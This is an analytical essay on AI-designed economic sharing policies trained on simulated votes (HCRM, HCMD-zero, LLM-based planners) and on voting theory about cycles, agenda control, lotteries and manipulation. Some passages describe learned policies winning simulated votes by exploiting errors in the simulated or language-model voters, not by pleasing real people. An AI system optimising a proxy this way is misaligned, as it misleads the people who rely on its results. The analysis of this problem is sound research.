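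The University of Exeter's July 2022 press release, *‘Democratic AI’ makes more favoured economic policy decisions*, overstates the result when it describes HCRM as more popular than any human-designed system. People designed the liberal egalitarian rule, and HCRM did not reliably beat it in the most unequal groups. HCRM also won 57.2% of votes against a policy trained on simulated players who only maximised their earnings, but that policy was not human-designed.

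### Did HCRM win majorities?

Koster and colleagues write that their policy, HCRM, "successfully won the majority vote". It did win a majority of the votes added together, but those votes came from many small groups rather than one large electorate. The 1,744 votes in the liberal egalitarian contest came from 436 groups of four. A policy needed at least three votes to win a majority in one of these groups, since two votes made a tie.

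With a total of 951 votes, HCRM could have won a majority in anywhere from 9% to 73% of groups. The share would be 73% if it won three votes in each of 317 groups and none in the rest, and 9% if it won a majority in 40 groups and exactly two votes in each of the others. The true share is probably well inside those limits. If each player had independently voted for HCRM with a probability of 54.5%, it would have won about 38% of the groups, tied in 37% and lost in 25%.

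The paper does not report how many groups HCRM won, and neither does Koster and colleagues' description of their data. They have released the data, so it should be possible to count the wins.

In one case, though, the published totals prove that HCRM won most groups. When tail players had 4 coins each, 36 groups compared HCRM with the libertarian rule, and 16 of the 108 tail players voted against HCRM. Those 16 players were in at most 16 groups, so in at least 20 groups all three tail players voted for HCRM, which is a majority however the head player voted.

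Because of the lottery, a policy with a majority of votes could still lose, so the votes are a good measure of which policy people preferred but don't show which policy won.

### The players and the setting

The players lived in Britain or the United States and were recruited through Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk, two websites where people do short online tasks for money. Koster and colleagues did not record personal information, so no one can check whether the players resembled the general public, or whether people of different ages, incomes or political views voted differently.

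The researchers also left out groups in the main contests if a player had dropped out. If people quit because a referee treated them badly, excluding their groups would make that referee look more popular than it was. The contest with human referees is somewhat reassuring. At least one vote was missing in 18 of its 61 groups, but HCRM won 62.2% of the votes in the 43 complete groups, almost the same as its overall share.

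The researchers assigned the larger endowment at random, so head players could not say that they had earned it by working harder or saving more than the others. Rules that discount a player's starting wealth would presumably meet more resistance if people felt they deserved that wealth.

A session of 20 to 30 minutes was long enough for a head player to notice low payouts and stop contributing, but too short to reveal problems that develop slowly, such as people finding ways around a rule. The vote affected only four more rounds. People who vote on a tax policy may have to live with it for years, and they can respond by working less or moving their money, neither of which was possible in the game.

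Players had no chance to debate the policies before voting. Sætra, Borgebund and Coeckelbergh (2022), in *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms*, object to the name "Democratic AI" partly for this reason. They argue that democracy also needs political leadership, organised groups and deliberation, during which people may change their minds. They describe the study as essentially experimental economics combined with machine learning, which seems fair, though it doesn't affect the vote counts. Koster and colleagues present the method as a way to find promising policies and say that elected representatives should decide whether to use them. Oliver Hauser, an economist and co-author of the study, calls the approach "only a prototype" in the University of Exeter's press release.

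The vote's most important limitation as evidence about manipulation is that nobody explained the policies to the players, who had to judge each one from a single game with three other people. A player could have rejected a good policy because someone in the group stopped contributing. Such accidents should mostly even out over hundreds of groups, so the overall vote still reflects how people react to a policy's usual results.

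Learning from experience did protect the players from some kinds of exploitation. They saw every payout, so HCRM could not have won votes with a hidden charge like the one in the sports club's small print. But as Koster and colleagues acknowledge, people sometimes choose differently when they read a description of their options than when they learn from experience, especially if the options involve risk. The experiment therefore covers only the first half of the informed-endorsement test, in which people vote without an explanation. A player who was happy with HCRM's payouts might still have objected on learning that somebody who gives one of their four coins can get almost nothing back.

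## What happens when simulated voters differ from real ones?

HCRM did slightly better with real voters than with simulated ones, but another policy trained the same way could do much worse, because the training score counts simulated votes, which are only predictions of real ones.

Training HCRM on real votes would have been far too expensive. Balaguer and colleagues, who used almost the same investment game for HCMD-zero, spent about $40,000 on a study that collected 1,242 ten-round games for training, or roughly $30 a game. At that price, HCRM's ten million training games would have cost about $300 million.

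### How errors turn into votes

Suppose a program compares 100 sharing rules, each of which would win exactly 50% of real votes against some rival. A simulation estimates each rule's vote share, and its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of five percentage points. On average, the highest estimate will be about 62%, because the program picks the rule whose error most inflates its share. The simulation overestimates the winner's share even though it is accurate on average across all 100 rules, and the overestimate grows as the program tries more rules.

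Errors also tend to be larger for policies unlike any in the data. Koster and colleagues note that a policy in training may produce payouts that no human player in their data received, and the simulated players still have to react to them.

In the earlier example, the head player gives 5 of their 10 coins and each tail player gives all 4. Suppose head players in the data always got something back and usually gave about half. A network trained on those games might predict that a head player would still give 5 coins under a new rule that paid them nothing. Each tail player would then get 9.1 coins a round, compared with 7.8 under the liberal egalitarian rule if the head player also gave 5 coins there. Over ten rounds, the vote formula predicts 2.97 votes out of 4 for the new rule. But if the head player stops contributing under it, each tail player gets only 6.4 coins a round, and the prediction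 falls to 0.03 votes.

A program that follows the gradient will gain simulated votes either by finding policies that people like or by finding policies that the simulation wrongly predicts they will vote for, and the second kind may be easier to find.

### A policy trained on selfish players

Something similar happened when Koster and colleagues trained a second policy without any human data on contributions. They replaced the imitation players with simulated players who tried to maximise their own earnings, and kept the rest of the method the same. These selfish players knew exactly how the sharing rule worked. After each round, a player became more or less generous, depending on which would have earned them more if everyone else's contributions had stayed the same. The selfish players voted by the same formula as the imitation players, so the experiment tested the effect of errors about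 how people play, not how they vote.

The resulting policy neglected the head player and paid out mainly to the tail players, who have three of the four votes. When Koster and colleagues tried it on real people, the head players quickly stopped contributing, and the tail players lost out as well. HCRM won 421 of 736 votes (57.2%) against this policy, and groups also earned more in total under HCRM.

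When endowments were equal, HCRM won about half the votes (71 of 148). Its lead therefore came entirely from the unequal groups, where it won 350 of 588 (59.5%).

The policy was trained on selfish simulated players, yet it failed because real players acted selfishly. One possible explanation is that the simulated players only considered small changes to their contributions, so they missed options that would have earned them more. Suppose the head player has 10 coins, and a rule pays them nothing for the first 5 they contribute and 1.2 coins for each one after that. A simulated player who gives 8 coins would get 1.2 back for giving one more, so they keep adding coins until they have contributed all 10 for a payout of 6. A real person could notice that it would be better to keep all 10.

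Koster and colleagues conclude that human data may be crucial for designing mechanisms. The experiment supports this for unequal groups, though it tested only one model of selfish behaviour. About two in five voters in those groups still preferred the policy built without human data, so a policy built with a better model of self-interest might have won as many votes as the one built with human data.

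### Learning in rounds

Imitation players have a different weakness. They go out of date as the policy changes, so Koster and colleagues retrained theirs on new games. HCMD-zero also collects new data as it trains, but it starts from a random policy and has people vote between two copies of the same policy.

A vote between two games played under the same policy is useful because the games rarely go the same way. The head player might contribute generously from the start and encourage everyone else in one game, but hold back in the other. The votes show which kind of game people prefer, and a program can then adjust the policy to make such games more common.

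Each round of Balaguer and colleagues' method has three steps:

1. New groups of four play ten rounds under the current policy and ten more under an identical copy, then vote for the one they want to play again.
2. The researchers train one model to predict contributions and another to predict votes, using the data from every round so far.
3. A program improves the policy by competing for simulated votes against a copy of itself.

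The vote model uses every player's endowment, contribution and payout in all ten rounds, a total of 120 numbers, so it can learn what people base their votes on. HCRM's vote formula assumed that only relative payouts mattered.

Balaguer and colleagues made 2,000 small adjustments to the policy in each of the first six rounds and 10,000 in the seventh. Making fewer adjustments keeps the policy close to the games in the data, where the simulated players are most reliable. But the researchers then need more rounds, and so more people, to make the same progress.

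The researchers stopped after seven rounds because later policies were gaining little over earlier ones in simulated votes. The latest policy had trained on the same simulated voters, so a policy that had learned to exploit their errors would also have passed this comparison.

In the final test, which used real people, HCMD-zero won 54.3% of votes against the liberal egalitarian rule. The reported p-value was below 0.06, meaning chance alone would produce such a lead up to 6% of the time, so the result narrowly misses the usual 5% standard. The vote share is almost the same as HCRM's 54.5%, which came from a larger test, and HCMD-zero needed only about a quarter as much training data.

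The final policy was also similar to HCRM, and it grew harsher on low contributors as training went on. Balaguer and colleagues give an example in which the tail players have 8 coins each but contribute only 2, and the head player contributes nothing. The policy from round four still gave the head player about 17% of the fund, while the final policy gave 6.1%. HCRM and HCMD-zero used different data, vote models and rivals. If HCRM's harshness had come from an error in one set of simulated voters, the second method would have been unlikely to reproduce it. The similarity between the two policies is probably better evidence for the policy than the 54.3% vote.

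### Did people's behaviour change?

Balaguer and colleagues also checked whether people played differently as the policy changed. They tested the simulated players from each round on human games from other rounds, using cross-entropy, which rises when a model gives a low probability to what people did. On the round-four games, the contribution models from rounds three and two scored 13.8% and 23.3% worse, respectively, than the round-four model. Older models were also worse at predicting votes in later rounds.

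Not all of this gap comes from changes in behaviour, because the round-four model also had a larger network and had trained on the games used in the test. Comparing the models from rounds two and three is fairer, since they were the same size and had never seen those games. The round-three model did better, although it had also learned from more groups of people (169 rather than 118). The results fit the idea that simulated players become outdated as a policy changes, but they don't show exactly how quickly.

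Collecting new data helps with this problem, but real people have to live under each unfinished policy, starting with a random one. That is harmless in a 20-minute game but unacceptable for a tax system. Balaguer and colleagues say their method is suitable only where such exploration is safe. For riskier cases, they suggest training the first policy on simulated data, which would make the early rounds depend on simulated people again.

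### Policies trained for other goals

Researchers can avoid simulated votes by training a policy for some other goal, but then the training doesn't aim to make it popular. In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) trained a program to set income taxes in a simple video-game economy. Four or ten simulated workers gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses. At the start of each of ten tax years, the program sets the tax rate for each income bracket, and the revenue goes back to the workers in equal shares. The workers learn to earn as much as they can without working too hard. The program learns to maximise a measure of the common good, such as equality multiplied by productivity. With four workers, it scored more than 12% higher on that measure than a well-known tax formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, and with ten workers it scored 8.6% higher.

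The workers also learned to reduce their taxes by moving income between years. Suppose the tax rate is 50% on the first 100 coins earned in a year and 10% on anything above that. Someone who earns 100 coins in each of two years pays 100 coins in tax, but someone who earns 200 in one year and nothing in the next pays only 60. Simulated players that imitate people would probably not discover this strategy unless somebody in the data had already used it. Selfish players can therefore help find loopholes, even though they were poor substitutes for real people in the investment game.

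Tacchetti and colleagues doubt that voters would accept the AI Economist's taxes. They describe a plan that took more than 50% of each extra coin at every income level and up to 80% on lower incomes, and call it unlikely to be "politically palatable". One of those colleagues, David Parkes, also worked on the AI Economist.

But their description does not fit every version of the project. *The AI Economist* (2020), an earlier paper, reports a higher top tax rate than either the Saez formula or a simulated version of US federal taxes. In the 2021 paper's main example, the highest rates fall on incomes between 39 and 160 coins, with lower rates below and above that range. The doubt about popularity is also a guess, because the simulated workers had no vote. Zheng and colleagues say their results are not ready for use as real policy.

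Koster, Pîslar and colleagues provide better evidence in their common-pool resource study, where they asked people what they thought. Their program, trained to maximise the players' total earnings, manages a shared pool of up to 200 units. In each round, it hands out units to four players, who decide how much to return and keep the rest. Whatever they return grows by 40%, so high earnings depend on keeping the pool from running out.

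Simulated players closely predicted how new people would behave under the learned policy. They were trained on several hundred human games played under many different mixtures of equal and proportional sharing. In the first experiment, people kept about 150% more under the learned policy than under the best of three rules the researchers designed. Simulated players can thus remain accurate under a new policy, perhaps because the training data covered a wide range of rules.

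The researchers then wrote a simpler rule that copied the main features of the learned policy. It mixes equal shares with shares in proportion to what each player last returned, and the weight on equal shares is (pool size/200)²². At 180 units the weight is only about 10%, but at the full 200 everyone gets the same. In a later experiment, players earned more in total under an updated version of the learned policy, but they rated the simple rule as fairer and easier to understand and were keener to play under it again.

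A policy that makes people better off on average can therefore be less popular than one that earns them less. But the players gave ratings rather than votes, and each group had played under only one of the two policies. The researchers also told players under the simple rule how it worked, but told those under the learned policy only that it aimed to make everyone as much money as possible, so some of the preference may have been for the better explanation.

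### Language models as voters

A newer approach simulates the electorate with language models, which learn to write and answer questions from huge amounts of text. They can give an opinion on a policy without new data from human players. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) simulates an economy with up to 100 workers, all played by Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model from Meta. The workers' earning power follows US census data, and each has a short biography, such as a 32-year-old entrepreneur who sees higher taxes as a punishment for success. The same model also acts as a planner that sets their taxes.

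In one version, the workers vote every year on whether to keep the planner or replace it, after reading the candidates' platforms. With three workers, two of them kept electing each other and left the third about 25% worse off. With 100 workers, the planner changed almost every year, and total welfare rose and fell with the quality of the winner's policy.

Karten and colleagues see these as realistic political dynamics. But stories of majorities exploiting minorities are common in the training text of language models, so a model could reproduce the pattern without predicting how any real group would vote. The study compares its taxes with the Saez formula and US federal rates, not with the choices of human voters. *TaxAgent* (2025) similarly reports that a language-model tax planner beat the Saez formula in simulation.

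When simulated voters are language models that read platforms, a policy can also win undeserved votes through its wording. This couldn't happen in HCRM, whose simulated voters could respond only to payouts. One of the sample platforms in *LLM Economist* comes with reasoning about "sounding fair to the median voter" while protecting the candidate's own profits. A program trained on language models' votes might learn phrases that sway the models but not people.

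### Can language models predict real votes?

In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026) tested how well Llama-3.1-8B and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a much more capable model from Anthropic, could predict the votes people reported in a large US election survey. For each of 10,912 survey responses from the 2012, 2016 and 2020 presidential elections, the models were given the person's race, gender, age, education, ideology and interest in politics, then predicted which of the two main candidates the person reported choosing.

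For 2020, both models predicted about 85% of individual votes correctly, and their estimates of the overall Democratic share were off by only 3.1 points for Claude and 1.4 points for Llama. But errors within groups were much larger. The table shows how far Claude's estimate of the Democratic share was above or below the reported share.

| Election | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | −8.5 points | +3.3 points |
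| 2016 | −9.4 points | +8.6 points |
| 2020 | −10.6 points | +3.5 points |

Among real voters, men were less likely than women to vote Democratic, but this gap was about three times too large among the voters Claude simulated. Llama's error was similar in 2012 and 2016 and somewhat smaller in 2020, so using Claude, the more capable model, did not solve the problem.

Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in a national total but still matter for a particular vote. Suppose 50% of women and 46% of men support a policy, and a model triples the gap, estimating 54% and 42%. In a population with equal numbers of men and women, the model's total of 48% is correct. In a trade union where 80% of members are women, the model predicts that the policy will pass with 51.6%, but it would fail with 49.2%. A program searching for policies that would win a vote in the union could choose this one because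 of the error.

Asking the model several times and averaging its answers does not correct its errors, because averaging removes only random errors and these were consistent. Qi and colleagues ran each prediction five times, and Claude gave the same answer every time for more than 99% of people.

Instructions to be fair did not reliably help either. When Qi and colleagues told Claude not to under-represent the preferences of a voter's racial or ethnic community, its largest error for any racial group in 2020 rose from 12.4 to 25.8 points. That error was for Native American voters, and the sample had only 89 of them, so the exact figures are uncertain. Leaving information out of the voter profiles had mixed effects. Removing gender reduced Claude's largest gender error in 2020 from 10.7 to 6.2 points with almost no loss of accuracy, but removing race raised its average error across racial groups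 by about 40%. Without real votes to check against, it would be hard to know which details to leave out.

*Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) is more positive. It reports that language models can reconstruct key features of real election results from people's social and demographic profiles, and attributes this to patterns in the models' training text. It does not present the method as a way to forecast elections or predict individual votes.

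Past presidential elections are also a relatively easy test, because people had discussed all three extensively online before the two models Qi and colleagues used were released. No such record exists for a newly invented rule for sharing money. To predict the vote on HCRM, a language model would have to work out how a head player would react to low payouts and how the tail players would feel once the fund began to shrink.

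## Is there a policy that no majority would vote to replace?

If a simulation predicted every vote perfectly, a program could use it to find a policy that beats whichever rival the researchers chose. But that policy might lose to a third one, which might lose to a fourth, and so on without end.

For example, four voters might divide 24 coins, with each voting for whichever division gives them more. The division (0, 4, 8, 12) gives the first voter nothing and the fourth 12.

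| Current division | Challenger | Voters who prefer the challenger |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 4, 8, 12) | (4, 8, 12, 0) | 1, 2 and 3 |
| (4, 8, 12, 0) | (8, 12, 0, 4) | 1, 2 and 4 |
| (8, 12, 0, 4) | (12, 0, 4, 8) | 1, 3 and 4 |
| (12, 0, 4, 8) | (0, 4, 8, 12) | 2, 3 and 4 |

Each challenger takes all 12 coins from the richest voter and gives 4 to each of the other three, so it wins by 3 to 1. After four votes, the group is back where it started.

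Any division of the 24 coins can be defeated the same way, because a challenger can take the coins of a voter who has some and share them among the other three. Even an equal split of 6 coins each loses to (8, 8, 8, 0) by 3 votes to 1. So no division is a Condorcet winner, and a program given its rival's division can always win three of the four votes.

### One dimension and several

Majority voting works much better when the options lie on a line. Suppose five colleagues are deciding how much each should pay towards a party, and their favourite amounts are £10, £20, £30, £40 and £50. Each likes an amount less the further it is from their favourite. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. £30 beats any lower amount because the colleagues who want £30, £40 and £50 vote for it, and it beats any higher amount because those who want £10, £20 and £30 do. The economist Duncan Black showed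 that under these conditions the favourite of the median (middle) voter always wins.

Dividing 24 coins among four people is a three-dimensional choice, because three of the four amounts can vary independently. With two or more dimensions, a stable winner requires a very unlikely balance of opinion. Charles Plott worked out the conditions in 1967, and *Conditions for Voting Equilibria in Continuous Voter Distributions* (McKelvey, Ordeshook and Ungar, 1980) extended them to very large electorates. In that version, for every group of voters who want to move the policy in some direction, an equally large group must want to move it in exactly the opposite direction.

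Suppose a five-member council is setting spending on parks and libraries, and each member votes for the budget closest to their favourite. Their favourites, in thousands of pounds with parks first, are (50, 50), (30, 50), (70, 50), (50, 30) and (50, 70). No other budget can win a majority against (50, 50), because any change that moves the budget closer to one outer member's favourite moves it further from the opposite member's, and the middle member votes against every change.

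Now the third member wants a little more for libraries and switches to (70, 60). The budget (49, 53) then beats (50, 50) by three votes to two, with support from the second, third and fifth members. Every other budget can also be beaten, so one member's small change of mind has left no stable winner.

*Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (McKelvey, 1976) examines what cycles in majority preference mean for whoever controls the order of votes. *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) proves, under fairly weak assumptions about what voters want, that a series of majority votes can generally lead from almost any policy to almost any other. The final policy can even be one that every voter likes less than some alternative.

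The coins show how this can happen. Suppose the voters start with an equal split, and someone proposes these divisions one at a time:

| Vote | Current division | Proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (6, 6, 6, 6) | (8, 8, 8, 0) | Passes 3 to 1 |
| 2 | (8, 8, 8, 0) | (11, 12, 0, 1) | Passes 3 to 1 |
| 3 | (11, 12, 0, 1) | (21, 0, 1, 2) | Passes 3 to 1 |
| 4 | (21, 0, 1, 2) | (3, 3, 3, 3) | Passes 3 to 1 |

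The last proposal throws away 12 coins, but three voters support it because they have almost nothing by then. After four majority votes, everyone has half of what they started with.

Voters who saw where the series was heading could stop it by voting against the first proposal. In the literature that *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* reviews, the person setting the agenda is almost a dictator if everyone votes sincerely, but has much less power if everyone votes strategically. The paper argues, however, that this literature considered only one type of agenda. With the wider range of agendas that real legislatures use, the agenda has more influence, even over strategic voters.

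Fiorina and Shepsle (1980), in *Equilibrium, Disequilibrium, and the General Possibility of a Science of Politics*, report that some authors thought these results made a science of politics impossible, while others were more relaxed. Feld, Grofman and Miller give one reason to be relaxed in *Limits on Agenda Control*. They found that votes move policy towards the centre of opinion much more easily than away from it, so plausible agendas will probably end near the middle. In the council example, this would mean budgets near (50, 50).

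Dividing money is probably a harder case. Each voter's favourite division gives that voter all the coins, so no two favourites are close together and there is less of a centre for policies to move towards.

### Who chooses the pair?

A single vote between two options can also give great power to whoever chooses the options. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) studies an official, such as a school superintendent, who wants the largest possible budget and makes voters a take-it-or-leave-it offer. If voters reject the offer, they get a fallback budget that the official doesn't control.

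Suppose the median voter wants to spend £50 million, and everyone minds overspending and underspending equally. If the fallback is £30 million, the official can get £70 million approved, since the median voter finds both amounts equally bad. If the fallback is zero, the official can get £100 million approved. A worse fallback lets the official spend more, so voters may be better off if the official can spend a moderate amount without asking them, because a "no" vote then does less damage.

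Romer and Rosenthal also describe a highway department that wants to replace an old bridge. If the old bridge is bad enough, a majority will approve a new one so expensive that every voter would have preferred something cheaper. This can happen without anyone lying to the voters or misreporting a preference.

The model simplifies voting by assuming that the official knows exactly what voters want, everyone votes, and there is only one vote. Romer and Rosenthal proposed testing it on Oregon's school districts, where the fallback budget depended on how much each district had spent in 1916, but they had no results yet. In *The Setter Model*, Rosenthal later acknowledged that the model puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on politics, though he also wrote that voting always involves some control of the agenda.

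### The rival as an agenda

Choosing a rival for a program to train against is a way of setting the agenda. Suppose the rival division is (24, 0, 0, 0). The program would win three votes by proposing either (21, 1, 1, 1) or (0, 8, 8, 8). If its score is the number of votes it wins, both proposals score the same, although the second gives three of the voters eight times as much.

HCRM's vote formula has nearly the same problem once voters are almost certain to support the policy, so a weak rival does little to push the program toward a good policy. Koster and colleagues used the strongest rival they could find, which is similar to giving voters a good fallback.

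In the preprint, Koster and colleagues present the choice of rival policies as a safeguard, writing that "humans retain control in part by specifying the competitors". This is true, but the people who choose the competitors may favour one policy. An official could put a preferred policy to a vote against one that nobody likes and then claim overwhelming support. A policy's vote share is hard to interpret without knowing which policy it ran against and who chose that rival.

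A strong rival is not complete protection either, because the program can search for that rival's particular weakness, just as (8, 8, 8, 0) exploits the equal split. Even a rule that ignores seats, as HCRM did, can exploit a rival this way. In a group with equal endowments, for instance, it could take money from whoever contributed least and share it among the other three. It could then win three votes at the fourth player's expense while applying the same formula to everybody. HCRM's harshness towards low contributors fits this pattern, although it also discouraged free riding.

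### Promises to a bare majority

Politicians who compete for votes have a similar incentive to favour some people over others. *Incentives to Cultivate Favored Minorities Under Alternative Electoral Systems* (Myerson, 1993) shows that this incentive exists even when all voters are alike. In its model, each candidate can promise an average of one coin per voter, and voters choose whoever promises them more. A candidate who promises everyone one coin loses to a rival who promises 1.25 coins to 80% of voters and nothing to the rest.

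With two candidates, the stable outcome is for both to promise each voter a random amount, with everything from 0 to 2 coins equally likely. Against a candidate who does this, a promise of 1 coin wins a voter half the time, and a promise of 1.5 coins wins three times out of four. Up to 2 coins, each extra coin promised to any voter raises the chance of winning that voter by 50 percentage points, so no other plan with the same budget can win more than half the votes on average. But the promises are very unequal. A quarter of the voters are offered less than half a coin, although nothing distinguishes them from the others.

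Voting rules that protect minorities do not necessarily help. In Myerson's model, candidates make the most unequal promises under rules that can guarantee minorities representation in elections with several seats.

The same incentive can make candidates neglect projects that would benefit everyone. *Theoretical comparisons of electoral systems* (Myerson, 1999) considers a budget that can either give voters an average of €1 or pay for a public good, such as clean air. If the good is worth €1.80 to every voter, a candidate can beat a rival who offers it by promising €1.90 to 52% of voters and nothing to the other 48%. This tactic fails only if the good is worth more than €2 to each voter.

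The problem gets worse with more candidates if each voter can choose only one. With five equally serious candidates, just over a fifth of the vote can win, so the good has to be worth more than €5 per voter. Under approval voting, where people can vote for any number of candidates, the threshold stays at €2. A ballot with many learned policies could therefore reward appeals to narrower groups than a ballot with two, depending on the voting rule.

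*Efficiency, Welfare and Political Competition* is more encouraging about waste. In its model, candidates who want the highest vote share can propose any affordable policy and also hand out special favours, and they choose policies that produce the greatest total benefit. The results probably differ partly because Myerson's candidates must choose between the public good and the handouts, while candidates who can combine them have more to give away if they waste nothing.

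But in the same model, at least one policy with the greatest total benefit wins a majority against any policy designed to balance efficiency with equality. Competition for votes can therefore discourage waste without protecting the people who lose out.

### When the money has to be earned

The 24 coins exist whatever the voters decide. In the investment game, there is little to share until players contribute, so the majority has a reason to treat the minority better.

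In the earlier example, each tail player contributes all 4 of their coins and gets about 7.8 back under the liberal egalitarian rule when the head player gives 5. If the head player gives nothing, the fund falls to 19.2 coins, or 6.4 for each tail player. Driving the head player away therefore costs each tail player about 1.4 coins a round.

The tail players can still take a great deal. Suppose the head player is willing to contribute c coins as long as they get c coins back. The fund is 1.6 × (12 + c). Repaying the head player leaves 19.2 + 0.6c for the tail players, or 6.4 + 0.2c each. Their share is highest when the head player contributes all 10 coins and gets 10 back, which gives each tail player 8.4.

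The head player then finishes the round with 10 coins, the same as if they had contributed nothing. Being able to withdraw protects their starting coins but doesn't get them any of the 6 extra coins their contribution produced, all of which they would have kept under the libertarian rule. The policy trained on selfish simulated players seems to have left head players with even less than 10 coins, since real head players stopped contributing.

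The limit is approximate, because people don't always stop where they begin to lose money. Some may accept a small loss to help the group, and others may refuse a small profit that seems unfair.

How much protection people get also depends on how much they can withhold. A tail player's 4 coins produce only 2.4 extra, so the others lose less by driving one away. A player with no coins would have no protection, because giving them nothing would not shrink the fund. In a vote on taxes, the same would be true of people too ill to work.

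Production doesn't get rid of cycles either. If all four players contribute everything, their 22 coins grow to 35.2. Once each player gets back what they put in, 13.2 coins are left to divide, and any division would lose a 3-to-1 vote to some other division. The need to keep people contributing reduces the amount a majority can divide, but it doesn't settle who should get it.

### Why the tournament had a single winner

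Even so, the tournament that Koster and colleagues held to find a rival for HCRM produced no cycles. This doesn't contradict the theory, because the tournament left out most of the policies that make cycles possible.

In the 24-coin cycle, the majority keeps changing. Voters 1, 2 and 3 win the first vote, then voter 3 loses everything in the second. The rules in the tournament couldn't single out one tail player this way. All three tail players had the same endowment, so any rule in the family gave them the same payout for the same contribution. They usually wanted similar things and had three of the four votes, so the contest was closer to a search for the rule that suited them best.

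The result might have been different in groups with four different endowments, such as the 10, 8, 5 and 3 coins used in some of the pilot games. There, a formula based on endowments can treat each player differently, so it could recreate the 24-coin cycle without referring to seats. The tournament probably had a clear winner partly because of the choice of rules and groups, so its result is weak evidence that people broadly agree about how to share money.

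The smooth vote formula alone does not explain the result. Suppose four players, each endowed with 4 coins, receive (8, 8, 8, 0) in every round of one game and (6, 6, 6, 6) in every round of another. The formula predicts almost exactly three of the four votes for the unequal division, so it would reproduce the cycle very well.

Some contests were also too close to rank the rules with confidence. The three published rules that ignored a player's own contribution came within 0.3 percentage points of tying with each other. A small cycle among them could easily go unnoticed, but would hardly matter, because all three lost heavily to the liberal egalitarian rule.

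### Self-play in a cycle

If voters' preferences form a cycle, training a policy against copies of itself, as in HCMD-zero, can cycle too. A program might start with (0, 4, 8, 12), find that (4, 8, 12, 0) beats it, and continue through the table until it returned to its first policy. Each version would beat the previous one by 3 to 1, so the program would appear to improve at every step.

After each round of training, Balaguer and colleagues held simulated votes between every pair of versions so far, with 100 repetitions for each pair. Later versions consistently won more votes against earlier ones, with no sign of a cycle.

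However, their rule for ending the training would not by itself distinguish a stable policy from a cycle. They planned to stop once the newest versions no longer beat all the older ones, or once the advantage became negligible. In the coin example, the fourth version loses 3 to 1 to the first, so the training would stop there too. Researchers therefore need to check why it stopped. A near-tie with recent versions suggests that the policy has settled, while a clear loss to an old version suggests a cycle. Even after a near-tie, an untested policy might beat all the ones the program tried.

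### Choosing by lottery

If every policy can lose to another, one answer is to choose among them at random. A maximal lottery sets the chances so that, on average, no single option would win more votes than the lottery's pick. In the 24-coin cycle, giving each of the four divisions a 25% chance works, because any one division is equally likely to beat the lottery's pick by 3 to 1, lose to it by 3 to 1, tie with it, or face itself.

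A slightly more complicated lottery works against every division of the 24 coins. It gives voter 1 a random amount between 0 and 12 coins and voter 2 the rest of the 12, then does the same for voters 3 and 4. A rival division that offers a voter 3 coins has a 25% chance of beating what the lottery gives them, and one that offers 6 coins has a 50% chance. Each coin adds at most one twelfth to the chance of winning a vote, so even a program that knows exactly how the lottery works can't find a division that wins more than two of the four votes on average. The same reasoning applies to the random promises in Myerson's model.

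Maximal lotteries also choose the Condorcet winner with certainty if there is one. Adding near-identical copies of a policy to the ballot doesn't increase the chance that the policy or one of its copies wins, which is useful when a program can produce thousands of variations in minutes.

The most obvious drawback of the lottery over all divisions is that a voter may get very little. In about 31% of draws, at least one voter gets less than one coin. Each voter receives 6 coins on average, the same amount an equal split would guarantee, so four voters who dislike risk would all prefer the equal split.

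A maximal lottery does not have to be fair on average either. A coin toss between (0, 4, 8, 12) and (8, 12, 0, 4) is also a maximal lottery over the four divisions in the cycle, but it gives two voters an average of 4 coins and the other two an average of 8.

A more serious problem is that the guarantee only applies to votes held after the draw. If voters could choose beforehand between the lottery and a fixed division of (8, 8, 8, 0), three of them would probably take the certain 8 coins over a gamble that averages 6. After the draw, a majority will prefer some other division to the one drawn. The lottery can therefore settle the division only if voters agree to it in advance and can't vote again after seeing the result.

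## Can voters and participants game a learned policy?

Some voters may gain by lying on their ballots, even in a vote that ends in a lottery. Suppose three voters rank the options A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, and the rule elects any option that two of them rank first. No option has two first places, so the rule needs a tiebreak. If the tiebreak picks A, the second voter, who likes A least, can get C elected instead by ranking C first, because C then has two first places.

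Choosing a different winner would only let another voter game the rule. If the rule picks B, the third voter can get A by ranking it first. If it picks C, the first voter can get B in the same way.

Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and Satterthwaite (1975), in *Strategy-proofness and Arrow's conditions*, independently proved a theorem about any rule that takes ranked ballots, lets voters rank the options in any order, and picks a single winner without using chance. If at least three options can win, then either the rule has a dictator, meaning one particular voter who always gets their favourite of the possible winners, or a voter can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences. Replacing the rankings with scores or stars would not prevent this, because Gibbard's more general result also covers other kinds of ballot.

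Friedgut, Keller and colleagues showed that situations where a false ballot succeeds need not be very rare. With three options, and a rule that is far from having a dictator and far from electing only two of the options, a random false ballot from a random voter succeeds with non-negligible probability. In the example, two of the second voter's five possible false ballots work. But random lies can also backfire, so a voter who wants to gain from lying still needs a rough idea of how the others will vote.

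### Two options or a lottery

The theorem doesn't apply to rules that allow only two possible winners or that use chance. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, gives the example of putting all the ballots in a hat, drawing one, and electing its first choice. Only the drawn ballot affects the result, so no voter has a reason to lie. Another strategyproof method is to draw two options at random and use the ballots to hold a majority vote between them.

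Gibbard called these methods unattractive but proved that the strategyproof alternatives are not very different. Every strategyproof lottery based on ranked ballots is a random mixture of rules under which only one voter's ballot counts and rules under which only two options can win.

Drawing one ballot at random and adopting its top choice can rule out a compromise that everyone would prefer to the draw. Suppose three people favour policy X, a fourth favours policy Y, and all four consider policy Z 90% as good as their favourite and the remaining policy worthless. The draw gives X a 75% chance, Y a 25% chance and Z no chance, although all four people would rather have Z for certain. Gibbard proved that, with three or more options, only a dictatorship is both strategyproof and free of this problem. Drawing a random pair of policies will often leave out a policy that would beat all the others.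 If a program has produced twelve policies, that policy has only a one in six chance of being in the pair.

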